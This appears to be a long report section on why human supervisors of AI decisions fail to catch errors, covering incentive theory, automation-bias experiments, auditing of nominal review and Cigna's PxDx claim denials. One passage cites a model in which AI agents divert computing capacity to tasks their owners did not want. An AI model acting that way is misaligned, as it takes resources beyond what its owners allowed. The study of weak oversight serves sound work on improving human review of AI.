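A more useful suggestion in the Wharton summary is to prefer AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI errs once in 1,000 cases overall, but all its errors fall in a recognisable 5% of cases, such as claims from areas with few weather stations. Within that group it errs once in 50, so a stake of only $375 gives a supervisor reason to check those files, and the supervisor can leave the rest alone. But if the deployer has defined the group wrongly, nobody will be checking the files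 outside it that contain errors.

### What payment for accuracy can't do

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) set out to prove that schemes more sophisticated than a flat bonus for each correct file don't escape the paradox either.

In the model, an AI errs with probability *p*, and a worker chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into each task. Each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last and adds less to *q(e)*, the chance of finding an error. The final answer is right with probability 1 − *p* + *p·q(e)*. The worker knows the error rate and the payment rule, and maximises the value of the pay minus the burden of the effort. The employer can't observe effort or pay less than zero, and can base pay only on which answers were right and on chance. This allows many schemes, including bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks and pay for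 agreeing with other workers.

Their Theorem 3.1 deals with pay that rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers, and with a worker who values every dollar equally. To keep effort above some fixed minimum, the expected payment *E[W]* must satisfy

*E[W] ≥ C / p*

where *C* is a constant that depends on the minimum effort. The reason is the same as for the $7,500 bonus. Extra effort changes accuracy only in proportion to *p*, so the reward for accuracy must grow in proportion to 1/*p* to compensate, and the worker collects most of it whatever he or she does.

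Theorem 3.2 allows any rule under which more correct answers never mean less pay. The employer might, for instance, pay very little until accuracy is almost perfect and then a great deal. The payment must still grow without limit as the AI improves, but the bound is much gentler. For a worker who values every dollar equally, it is

*E[W] ≥ C · log(1/p)*

When the error rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, this bound only doubles, while the bound in Theorem 3.1 rises a hundredfold. This bound rises faster if the worker values each extra dollar less than the last.

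Both results arise because a good AI makes an idle supervisor hard to tell from a diligent one. If the AI gets one file in 1,000 wrong, a supervisor who approves 1,000 files unread will let through one mistake on average, and one who checks them all will let through 0.2. The idle supervisor has a 37% chance of a perfect record, compared with 82% for the diligent one. A perfect record is therefore only weak evidence of care, and an employer that rewards it will often reward idleness.

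The proof of Theorem 3.2 requires a single payment rule that works at every error rate, so it doesn't rule out a scheme designed for one particular AI. Suppose the deployer pays a bonus only when all 1,000 files in a batch are right. Checking them costs the supervisor $6,000 of effort and raises the chance of the bonus from 37% to 82%, so a bonus of about $13,300 is enough to make checking worthwhile. The deployer then pays roughly $11 a file on average, far less than $7,500 and well under the $80 of harm that each check prevents. If the AI improves to one error in 10,000 files, a supervisor who checks nothing gets a perfect batch 90% of the time, and the bonus would have to rise to about $80,000 to have the same effect. The deployer could use bigger batches instead, but it would have to keep redesigning the scheme as the AI changed.

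A batch bonus has two worse problems. The diligent supervisor loses $13,300 through bad luck almost one time in five, and the deployer has to find out whether all 1,000 files were right. Unless mistakes come to light on their own, the deployer must recheck the whole batch more reliably than the supervisor did, and a deployer that can do that cheaply hardly needs the supervisor.

The theorems show that paying for accuracy alone is a poor way to get vigilance, but they don't rule out paying for it in other ways. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the files, so that the reward for checking depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than on how often the AI fails. Huang and colleagues consider paying for the checking itself where an employer can observe it, and find that this makes checking worthwhile for more workers.

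### Rewarding speed

Most employers pay supervisors for the number of files they finish, which is easy to count, and not for accuracy. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this can be worse than offering no incentive.

They start from the premise that most jobs consist of several tasks that compete for the same attention. In one example, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is courteous or attentive to detail. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain total amount and doesn't care how that work is divided among tasks. With a fixed fee, the contractor is therefore willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a reward for punctuality, the contractor spends no time on detail, because that time could earn money if spent on finishing punctually.

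Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract of this kind is a fixed fee with no reward for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The result is this extreme because they treat the two kinds of effort as perfect substitutes. In their more general model, a reward for the measured task does less damage if doing that task makes the unmeasured one easier, and more if it makes the unmeasured one harder.

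Checking a file takes time that a supervisor could spend approving others, so paying per file can discourage checks even if the firm never tells anyone to skip them. A reviewer who spends six minutes on a check could have approved 12 files at thirty seconds each. If the firm pays 50 cents per finished file, the check costs the reviewer $6 in lost pay on top of $6 of effort. This doubles the cost of a check, *c*, and so doubles every stake in the table. At one error in 1,000, the reviewer would need $15,000 at stake, instead of $7,500, to have reason to check.

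Under the theory, an employer can also encourage careful work by rewarding the competing work less, so a deployer that can't measure care can stop paying for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones in different jobs. An insurer could give routine payments to staff with output targets and proposed refusals to staff on a fixed salary. A fixed salary removes one reason to be careless, but it doesn't by itself make anyone careful.

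### How competition reaches the supervisor

A firm that dropped its speed targets would have to pay for the slower work, and its competitors might not. Suppose two insurers use an AI that errs once in 1,000 cases, and each expects to bear 5% of the harm from its mistakes. Each check costs $6 and prevents an average of $80 in harm, but saves the insurer only $4. An insurer that checks every file therefore loses $2 a file compared with one that checks none, or $2 million a year on a million files. Managers who think preventing the harm is worth the expense have to justify it to the firm's owners or charge customers more for a benefit those customers can't see.

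A firm might not abolish the check, since a regulator or its own policy may require it. It is easier to keep the requirement and cut the time allowed for it. The reviewer must still approve every file but now has thirty seconds for each, when a proper check takes six minutes. Anyone who wants to check properly must work the remaining time unpaid or accept worse output figures. This shifts the cost of checking from the firm to the supervisor.

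*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that companies count only the immediate benefits of using AI and leave society with the risk, unless liability or prices make them pay for it. The arithmetic supports a more conditional claim. Competition makes it costly to check more than is profitable, but whether that results in too little checking depends on how much of the harm the firms bear. If the two insurers bore 10% of the harm, each check would save them $8, and the one that skipped checks would be at a disadvantage, provided the losses arrived soon enough for anyone to notice.

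More checking by every firm is not always an improvement. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents may divert computing capacity to tasks their owners didn't want, and owners can pay for verification that discourages this. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off. The model has no human reviewers approving decisions, so it applies to them only indirectly, but it suggests that a rule requiring every firm to verify more could achieve less than one firm's experience would indicate.

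### Conscience, reputation and fear of dismissal

Real supervisors are less selfish than the one in the model. Many are doctors, nurses or lawyers with professional duties, and most people would rather not harm a stranger. How much this helps depends on what they care about.

A supervisor may care about the outcome. When the AI makes one error in 1,000 decisions, they will check if they mind somebody else's $100,000 loss as much as losing $7,500 themselves, and many people might. At one error in 10,000, they would have to mind it as much as losing $75,000. Concern for outcomes therefore becomes a weaker motive as the AI improves, just as financial incentives do.

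Other people refuse to sign what they haven't read. If signing an unread file bothers them more than six minutes of work does, they will check it however rarely the AI makes errors. A professional rule against signing unread files should therefore do more to keep people checking accurate systems than a general appeal to think of the patient.

However, a conscientious reviewer may not have enough time. Spending six minutes on each of 100 files a day takes ten hours. *Flow-by-Flow* also notes that even a motivated supervisor can examine only so much. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work willingly without incentive pay, but only up to a limit. The Wharton summary goes further and concludes that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That seems right for reviewers who are motivated by concern about outcomes. It seems too pessimistic about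 those who refuse to sign unread files and have time to read them, although their attention may drift too.

Reputation gives a supervisor the most reason to check when somebody else is likely to discover an error and know who was responsible. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) gives the example of lawyers, whom US courts have punished for filing AI-invented citations. It argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because sanctions, malpractice claims and reputational damage cost more than checking. The sanctions are evidence that the penalty is real, but they don't show how many lawyers check.

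Lawyers are also an unusually favourable case for the model. An opponent has a strong reason to look up a citation, the lawyer's name is on the filing, and checking that a case exists takes a minute or two. Few of these conditions hold for an insurance reviewer. The customer usually doesn't know the reviewer's name, may never appeal, and may wait a year for a ruling if they do.

Fear of dismissal depends on how much better the job is than the alternatives. Suppose a reviewer would lose $20,000 in income if dismissed, and one in ten missed errors leads to dismissal. Each missed error then costs the reviewer $2,000 on average. That is more than enough to make checking worthwhile if the AI makes one error in 100 decisions, when the threshold is $750, but far too little if it makes one in 1,000.

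AI may also make these jobs less worth keeping. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. In their model, careful work always succeeds, careless work sometimes succeeds, and the firm can't fine anyone for failure. Suppose careless work succeeds 90% of the time and saves the worker $6 of effort. Care raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the firm must pay the worker at least $60 per success to make care worthwhile. If AI widens the saving to $10, the firm must pay at least $100. It may instead accept careless work for less pay, even where careful work would create more value overall. Workers in such jobs earn no more than they could get elsewhere, so they lose little if they are dismissed.

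The threat of losing a job can also discourage checking. Managers see every month who has missed an output target, but they may never learn who missed an error. Former NaviHealth employees said they could lose their jobs for missing the company's target for nursing-home stays. If each extra check adds a 0.1% chance of losing a job worth $20,000, it costs the supervisor another $20 in expected losses. This raises the cost of checking from $6 to $26 and, at one AI error in 1,000, the stake needed to justify it from $7,500 to $32,500.

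## Testing whether supervisors catch the AI's errors

The condition for checking treats the detection rate, *q*, as a given number. Researchers can measure it by giving people AI output that contains known mistakes and counting how many they find. People often miss a large share, and the three main explanations are that their attention lapses, they lack the ability to recognise the mistakes, or they have too little incentive to look. A deployer needs to know which explanation applies before choosing a remedy such as training, which won't help an expert who is bored, or a bonus, which won't help a novice who can't read a mammogram.

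### Physicians with a failing AI

In November 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six (12.5%) said unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

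In the last stage, every suggestion was wrong, so physicians could be right only by rejecting the AI's answer. They were right in about 58% of cases, so they weren't following it blindly. At the start, though, they were right in 81% of cases, while the AI alone would have scored 90%. They seem to have overruled the AI too often when it was usually right and not often enough when it was always wrong, which would be expected if they hadn't noticed much difference in its accuracy.

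Cognitive forcing, a common proposal for improving oversight, makes supervisors reach their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. In the trial, the group that did this got 52% right in the last stage, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small, so this is better evidence that the technique didn't help than that it does harm.

The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Real systems also seldom fail so abruptly, and a slower decline would probably be even harder to notice. A physician can reject several suggestions without realising that the system has broken down, and only that realisation would lead someone to switch it off.

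### How people miss a hidden defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at where checking fails. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

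Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. To find the defect, a participant had to read the code closely or think to test a charge with an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

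The researchers traced what participants did in each task, so it is possible to say how the other 43 defects got through:

| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

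Most of the misses are outside the top row, so they can't be explained simply by people not bothering. The 23 generic checks are harder to classify, because someone who asks the agent to "check" its own work may be unable to think of a better test or may not want to spend time on one. Both probably happened. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, and one said the tasks felt too low in stakes to deserve more effort. Ability also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members, respectively. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

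Participants also judged their own success poorly. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A supervisor's assurance that a file is fine is therefore weak evidence.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant began to think the questions contained a trap.

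People seemed to stay alert only briefly after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The last figure comes from six people, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

### Whether a better AI makes people careless

If supervisors weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they should check a more accurate AI less. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, paying them their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged whether 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he could mark the recruiters' answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and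 the others had an AI and were told in advance how accurate it was.

The main results leave out the first 12 applications, which were for practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. They also adjust for differences between the recruiters:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
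| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

In this experiment, recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those with none. They were one percentage point less accurate than those with the 75% AI, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). That gap approaches statistical significance (*p* of 0.05 to 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that also reflects the recruiters' confidence. Yet people often cite the experiment as proof that better AI leads to worse decisions. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the claim in Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than those with low-quality AI or none. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard presents a sentence about workers "mindlessly following" an AI that seems too good as the study's key insight, but in the paper that sentence introduces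 the hypothesis.

Collins also doubts that recruiters were responding to the accuracy figures. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the other that its AI had performed "well" with "some" mistakes, so the wording could have produced the effect. Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if somebody repeats the experiment, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. That seems fair, because ten extra seconds on a 20-second task is a large effect and the one the theory predicts most directly. But the slower recruiters didn't open significantly more of each application, so it isn't clear how much of the extra time they spent checking.

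The table also shows that recruiters lowered accuracy by overruling the AI, which is a separate problem from inattention. One group knew that its AI was right more than 99% of the time, but overruled it often enough that the group's accuracy was only 85%. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate were right only 74% of the time. Collins concludes that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

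### How far expertise protects people

Both novices and experts follow bad advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

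Other medical experiments have found the same pattern with smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, invented AI advice about ear infections misled medical students most and did not, on balance, mislead doctors with at least 11 years of experience. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors were also wrong in 66% of cases and people recruited online in 75.5%.

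Expertise may help less when supervisors have to learn from results whether to trust the system at all. Vinas, Blanco and Matute, in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. DHInsights reports that in one of their experiments, doctors failed to notice that a treatment did nothing, even though patients recovered equally often with and without it. The doctors did about as badly as lay people in an earlier study. Years of reading scans probably don't teach a radiologist how to keep track of an algorithm's record.

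Explanations from the AI don't reliably help supervisors catch its errors. In an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when its prediction came with a written explanation. Much of the increase was on questions where the prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

### Too little time

Even an able supervisor who wants to check the AI's work may not have time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, did it again after seeing an AI's estimate. In both rounds, they judged half of the images under a time limit.

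About 7% of the time, wrong advice from the AI led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. The time limit didn't make this more common, although with only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. The time limit did make the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts moved further toward the AI's number. The AI still improved the experts' overall performance and offset some of the harm from time pressure, so a deployer looking only at average accuracy might not notice a problem.

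Rosbach and colleagues cite two earlier studies with conflicting results. People relied on automation more when hurried in one study and less in the other. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the first effect as well established. Its experiment validated a new measure of reliance on AI by giving programmers either one hour or four for a task, on the assumption that a good measure would give the hurried group higher scores. Because of that assumption, the experiment can't count as independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

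*Flow-by-Flow* also cites evidence from ordinary office work that doesn't involve AI. When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. The lost time is the likelier cause, since promotion presumably doesn't make examiners less able, and approving an application is usually the quickest way to finish it.

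### Rare errors

Nearly all these experiments used an AI that was wrong far more often than most deployers would accept. That probably makes people look better at catching errors than they are, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

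People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Wanting stronger evidence is partly sensible, because a doubtful shape is less likely to be a weapon where weapons are rare. It reduces false alarms but causes more misses, which is a bad trade when a miss does far more damage than a false alarm.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. Lack of ability can't easily explain the difference, because specialists read the same images both times.

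Nobody has shown how far detection falls when an AI errs once in 1,000 or 10,000 cases. Observing even 50 natural errors at a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 50,000 reviewed cases. Even much higher error rates can produce too few errors to study. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on reviewing AI drafts, but the sample included no faulty drafts at a 2% error rate and only one at 5%, so it couldn't test whether detection falls when errors are rare. The size of the effect may also differ between scanning images and reading insurance files.

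### What happens when people must answer for their decisions

The main research comparing people who had to justify their decisions with people who didn't comes from aviation. It predates the experiments by Dissanayake, Rosbach and Dell'Acqua, which didn't make that comparison. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave students simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

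Professional pilots responded less to being held accountable. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that imposing accountability on pilots in a simulator made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but careful people may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots may have responded less because they already take responsibility for a flight as part of the job, so an experimenter's request adds little. If so, telling doctors that they are accountable for an AI's decisions may not add much either.

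It also matters what people have to explain, and to whom. In their review of the wider psychology, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more self-critically when they know beforehand that they must explain how they decided, rather than how things turned out, to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When they know what the audience wants, they tend to shift their views toward the audience's. NaviHealth's case managers, for example, knew which answer would cause them no trouble.

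Accountability for results can work better in other settings. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered only for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time.

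Forecasters, however, regularly find out how good their own judgment was, whereas a reviewer's results mostly reflect the AI's accuracy. Asking reviewers to explain how they reached a decision should therefore reveal more about their judgment than asking how many decisions turned out well. This is an inference from research on other tasks, and an experiment could test it by having people supervise a reliable AI under both kinds of accountability.

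### Losing the skill to supervise

Most of these experiments are short, but supervising for years may change what people notice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, set out the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who no longer do the work lose their skill and their understanding of the process, yet they usually have to take over when the work is difficult. Bainbridge also noted that if a firm installs a computer because it decides better than people do, it is odd to ask a person to judge whether the computer is right.

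Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission to continue, so its users get used to approving. The paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but leave the developers understanding less of the code they are supposed to review. Mitchell and colleagues also worry, as Mello and colleagues do, that careless approvals will be used to train later models.

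Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and it draws on studies of people who used AI to write or learn, which is not quite the same as supervising it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that the medical literature seldom raised skill loss and that no study it covered had systematically followed clinicians over time to measure that loss.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI to detect growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before and 22% after. The centres were not assigned at random, so differences in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. If the AI was the cause, experienced specialists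 lost a noticeable amount of skill within months.

### From the laboratory to the job

Several features of these experiments probably make supervisors seem better at catching errors than they are. Participants know they are being tested, and some expect planted errors. They see many errors in a short time, which keeps them alert. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, and *Counting the Bandages* cites work by Kumar and colleagues showing that tests with planted defects can overstate detection.

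Other features of the experiments make people look worse at catching errors than they would be at work. Dratsch and colleagues built up their radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 30% of the rest wrong, an error rate few hospitals would tolerate in a real product. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the results directly to practice for this kind of reason. A doctor at work can usually consult the patient's history or a colleague, and knows that a mistake can harm a real patient. A recruiter hired for an hour to take part in a study will never have to work with the people they choose.

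The direction of an effect is therefore more likely than its size to hold in other settings. Radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare in their daily work, and patent examiners searched less when they had fewer hours. But a detection rate of 39% for short Python tasks, or 58% for heart sounds, is weak evidence of how many wrong refusals a claims reviewer would catch. An insurer that assumes its reviewers catch 80% of the AI's errors needs to test that on its own reviewers, with its own files and the time it actually gives them.

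## Telling real review from approval in name only

A regulator, judge or new manager who wants to know whether supervisors are checking AI decisions usually has only records to go on, because the decisions have already been made. The approvals may have been nominal review, meaning approval by a person who did not or could not examine the decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may confuse a human's presence with a human's judgement. A signature looks the same whether or not the supervisor examined the decision, so an auditor needs other evidence: how long each case took, how often supervisors overrode the system, whether anyone ever stopped it, and whether a supervisor can explain an old approval.

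### Time, stops and explanations

Most software logs when a user opens and closes a file, so time per case is easy to collect. It can rule out a proper check but can't confirm one. Nobody reads a 40-page medical record in two seconds, but a reviewer who keeps it open for six minutes may have been doing something else. Averages can also mislead. A three-minute average may mean three minutes on every file, or 27 minutes on one file in ten and 20 seconds on each of the others. Uneven reviewing is sensible if the difficult files get the long reviews, so an auditor should check which files got them.

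It also helps to follow the same reviewers for months. Spatola found that people came to rely more on AI assistance designed for immediate efficiency, and that this reliance then made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. A deployer that measures only the first few weeks may record faster work but miss that reviewers become less vigilant.

If nobody has ever used their power to stop a system, it may have worked well, or people may have been afraid to touch it. To help tell which, an auditor can ask about past faults, including who noticed them, how long the system kept running afterwards, whose permission a stop required and what happened to the person who asked for it. A deployer with no such faults in its history can run a drill.

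Asking supervisors to explain a past approval is slower, but a good explanation is harder to fake. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose doing this at the companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code. An independent auditor would question the people responsible for a chosen piece of work for perhaps 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. They would have to explain, without help from an AI, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They would get too little notice to study the work beforehand, because the audit is meant to test what they understood when they approved it. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had learned what they were missing, but the failure wouldn't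 count against them in performance reviews.

A team would pass if, for each important question, at least one member could answer it. This is weaker than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which a single person has to meet.

A small number of audits can be enough. If people can't explain 25% of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If they can't explain 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These numbers depend on how often people can't explain their work, not on how often the AI errs, so the audits stay just as effective as the AI improves. Small samples reliably detect only widespread ignorance, though. If people couldn't explain 10% of their work, 17 audits would expose no failures about one time in six.

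A reviewer can also understand a decision and still miss its errors, and the proposal comes with no trial showing that people who pass catch more of them. It would need adapting for other jobs, too, because an insurance reviewer who handles 80 files a day won't remember one from March. An auditor could instead hand back a file from the same week, ask which documents determined the outcome, and compare the answer with the log of what the reviewer opened.

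### What a low override rate means

A supervisor who has approved 1,000 cases in a row without an override looks negligent. Whether that is fair depends on the AI error rate, *p*, and the detection rate, *q*. Suppose a diligent supervisor finds 80% of the AI's errors and never overrides a correct decision. The chance of an override in any one case is then *p* × *q*, and the chance of making none in *n* cases is

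*(1 − p · q)ⁿ*

If the AI errs once in 100 cases, this probability is 0.992 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.03%. If the AI errs once in 10,000 cases, the probability is about 92%.

| AI error rate | Chance that a diligent supervisor makes no override in 1,000 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one override |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% | about 370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | about 3,700 |
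| 1 in 10,000 | 92% | about 37,000 |

A supervisor who signs everything unread never overrides the AI, however bad it is. If the AI makes one error in 100 decisions, that supervisor is about 3,000 times as likely as a diligent one to approve 1,000 in a row, so such a run is close to proof that the files went unread. If the AI makes one error in 10,000, that supervisor is only 1.08 times as likely to do so, and the run is almost worthless as evidence. At that lower error rate, someone who reviews 80 files a day would have to work for about two years before the absence of overrides meant much.

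Pooling the records of many supervisors helps, because fifty of them would get through 37,000 files in under ten working days. If none had overridden anything, it would be reasonable to suspect that few were checking. But a few careful people can produce all of a department's overrides, so a normal total doesn't show that everyone is checking.

Frequent overrides don't prove that review is good either. If the AI errs once in 100 cases and supervisors catch 80% of the errors, they will make about eight correct overrides in 1,000 cases. They will make the same number if the AI errs once in ten cases and they catch only 8% of the errors. A supervisor could also reach eight overrides by rejecting files at random, and if the AI errs once in 100 cases, those rejections would probably catch no errors. To distinguish these possibilities, the deployer needs to either have an independent person recheck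 a random sample of approved cases or plant known errors, which avoids waiting for the AI to fail.

### Health insurers

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, kept unusually clear records of its reviewers' speed. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described internal documents about a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the diagnosis on a doctor's bill is one that Cigna accepts as a reason for the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs, for denial. Over two months in 2022, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

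Even without that average, the number of denials is strong evidence against real review. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

With so many cases, the number of overrides would be informative even if the software were excellent. If one in 10,000 of its proposed denials were wrong, a doctor who caught 80% of the mistakes would have rejected about ten of the 121,000 proposals, and almost certainly at least one. ProPublica doesn't report how many the doctors rejected.

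Cigna's reasons for refusing one patient's claim also suggest a poor review. It refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, a reason that would rule out testing anyone for the first time. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified.

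The documents show some of the pressure on reviewers. Cigna sent medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. In a presentation, the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica doesn't report that the company punished slow doctors. The claim that doctors never opened the files rests on accounts from former employees, including Alan Muney, the executive whose team built the system. Muney defended the system, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that manual reviews would require hiring many more doctors.

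Cigna replied that PxDx simply matches codes, without AI or algorithms, and that it applies to about 50 low-cost procedures after patients have received them. The company says it automatically pays 94% of these claims, that doctors can resubmit the rest with a corrected code, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In a 2025 court filing, Cigna again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

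Nobody can evaluate a medical file in 1.2 seconds, whether or not the software counts as AI. But that speed doesn't prove the denials were wrong. If the code-matching was nearly always right, the doctors' signatures added nothing, but few patients lost money they were owed.

We can't tell from appeals how often the PxDx denials were right. ProPublica later reported that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited appeals in a different process, prior authorization, where about 80% of appealed denials were overturned. If 5% of PxDx patients appealed and 80% of them won, at least 4% of the denials were wrong, but we still wouldn't know how many of the patients who simply paid had been wrongly denied. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the others might not have won as often.

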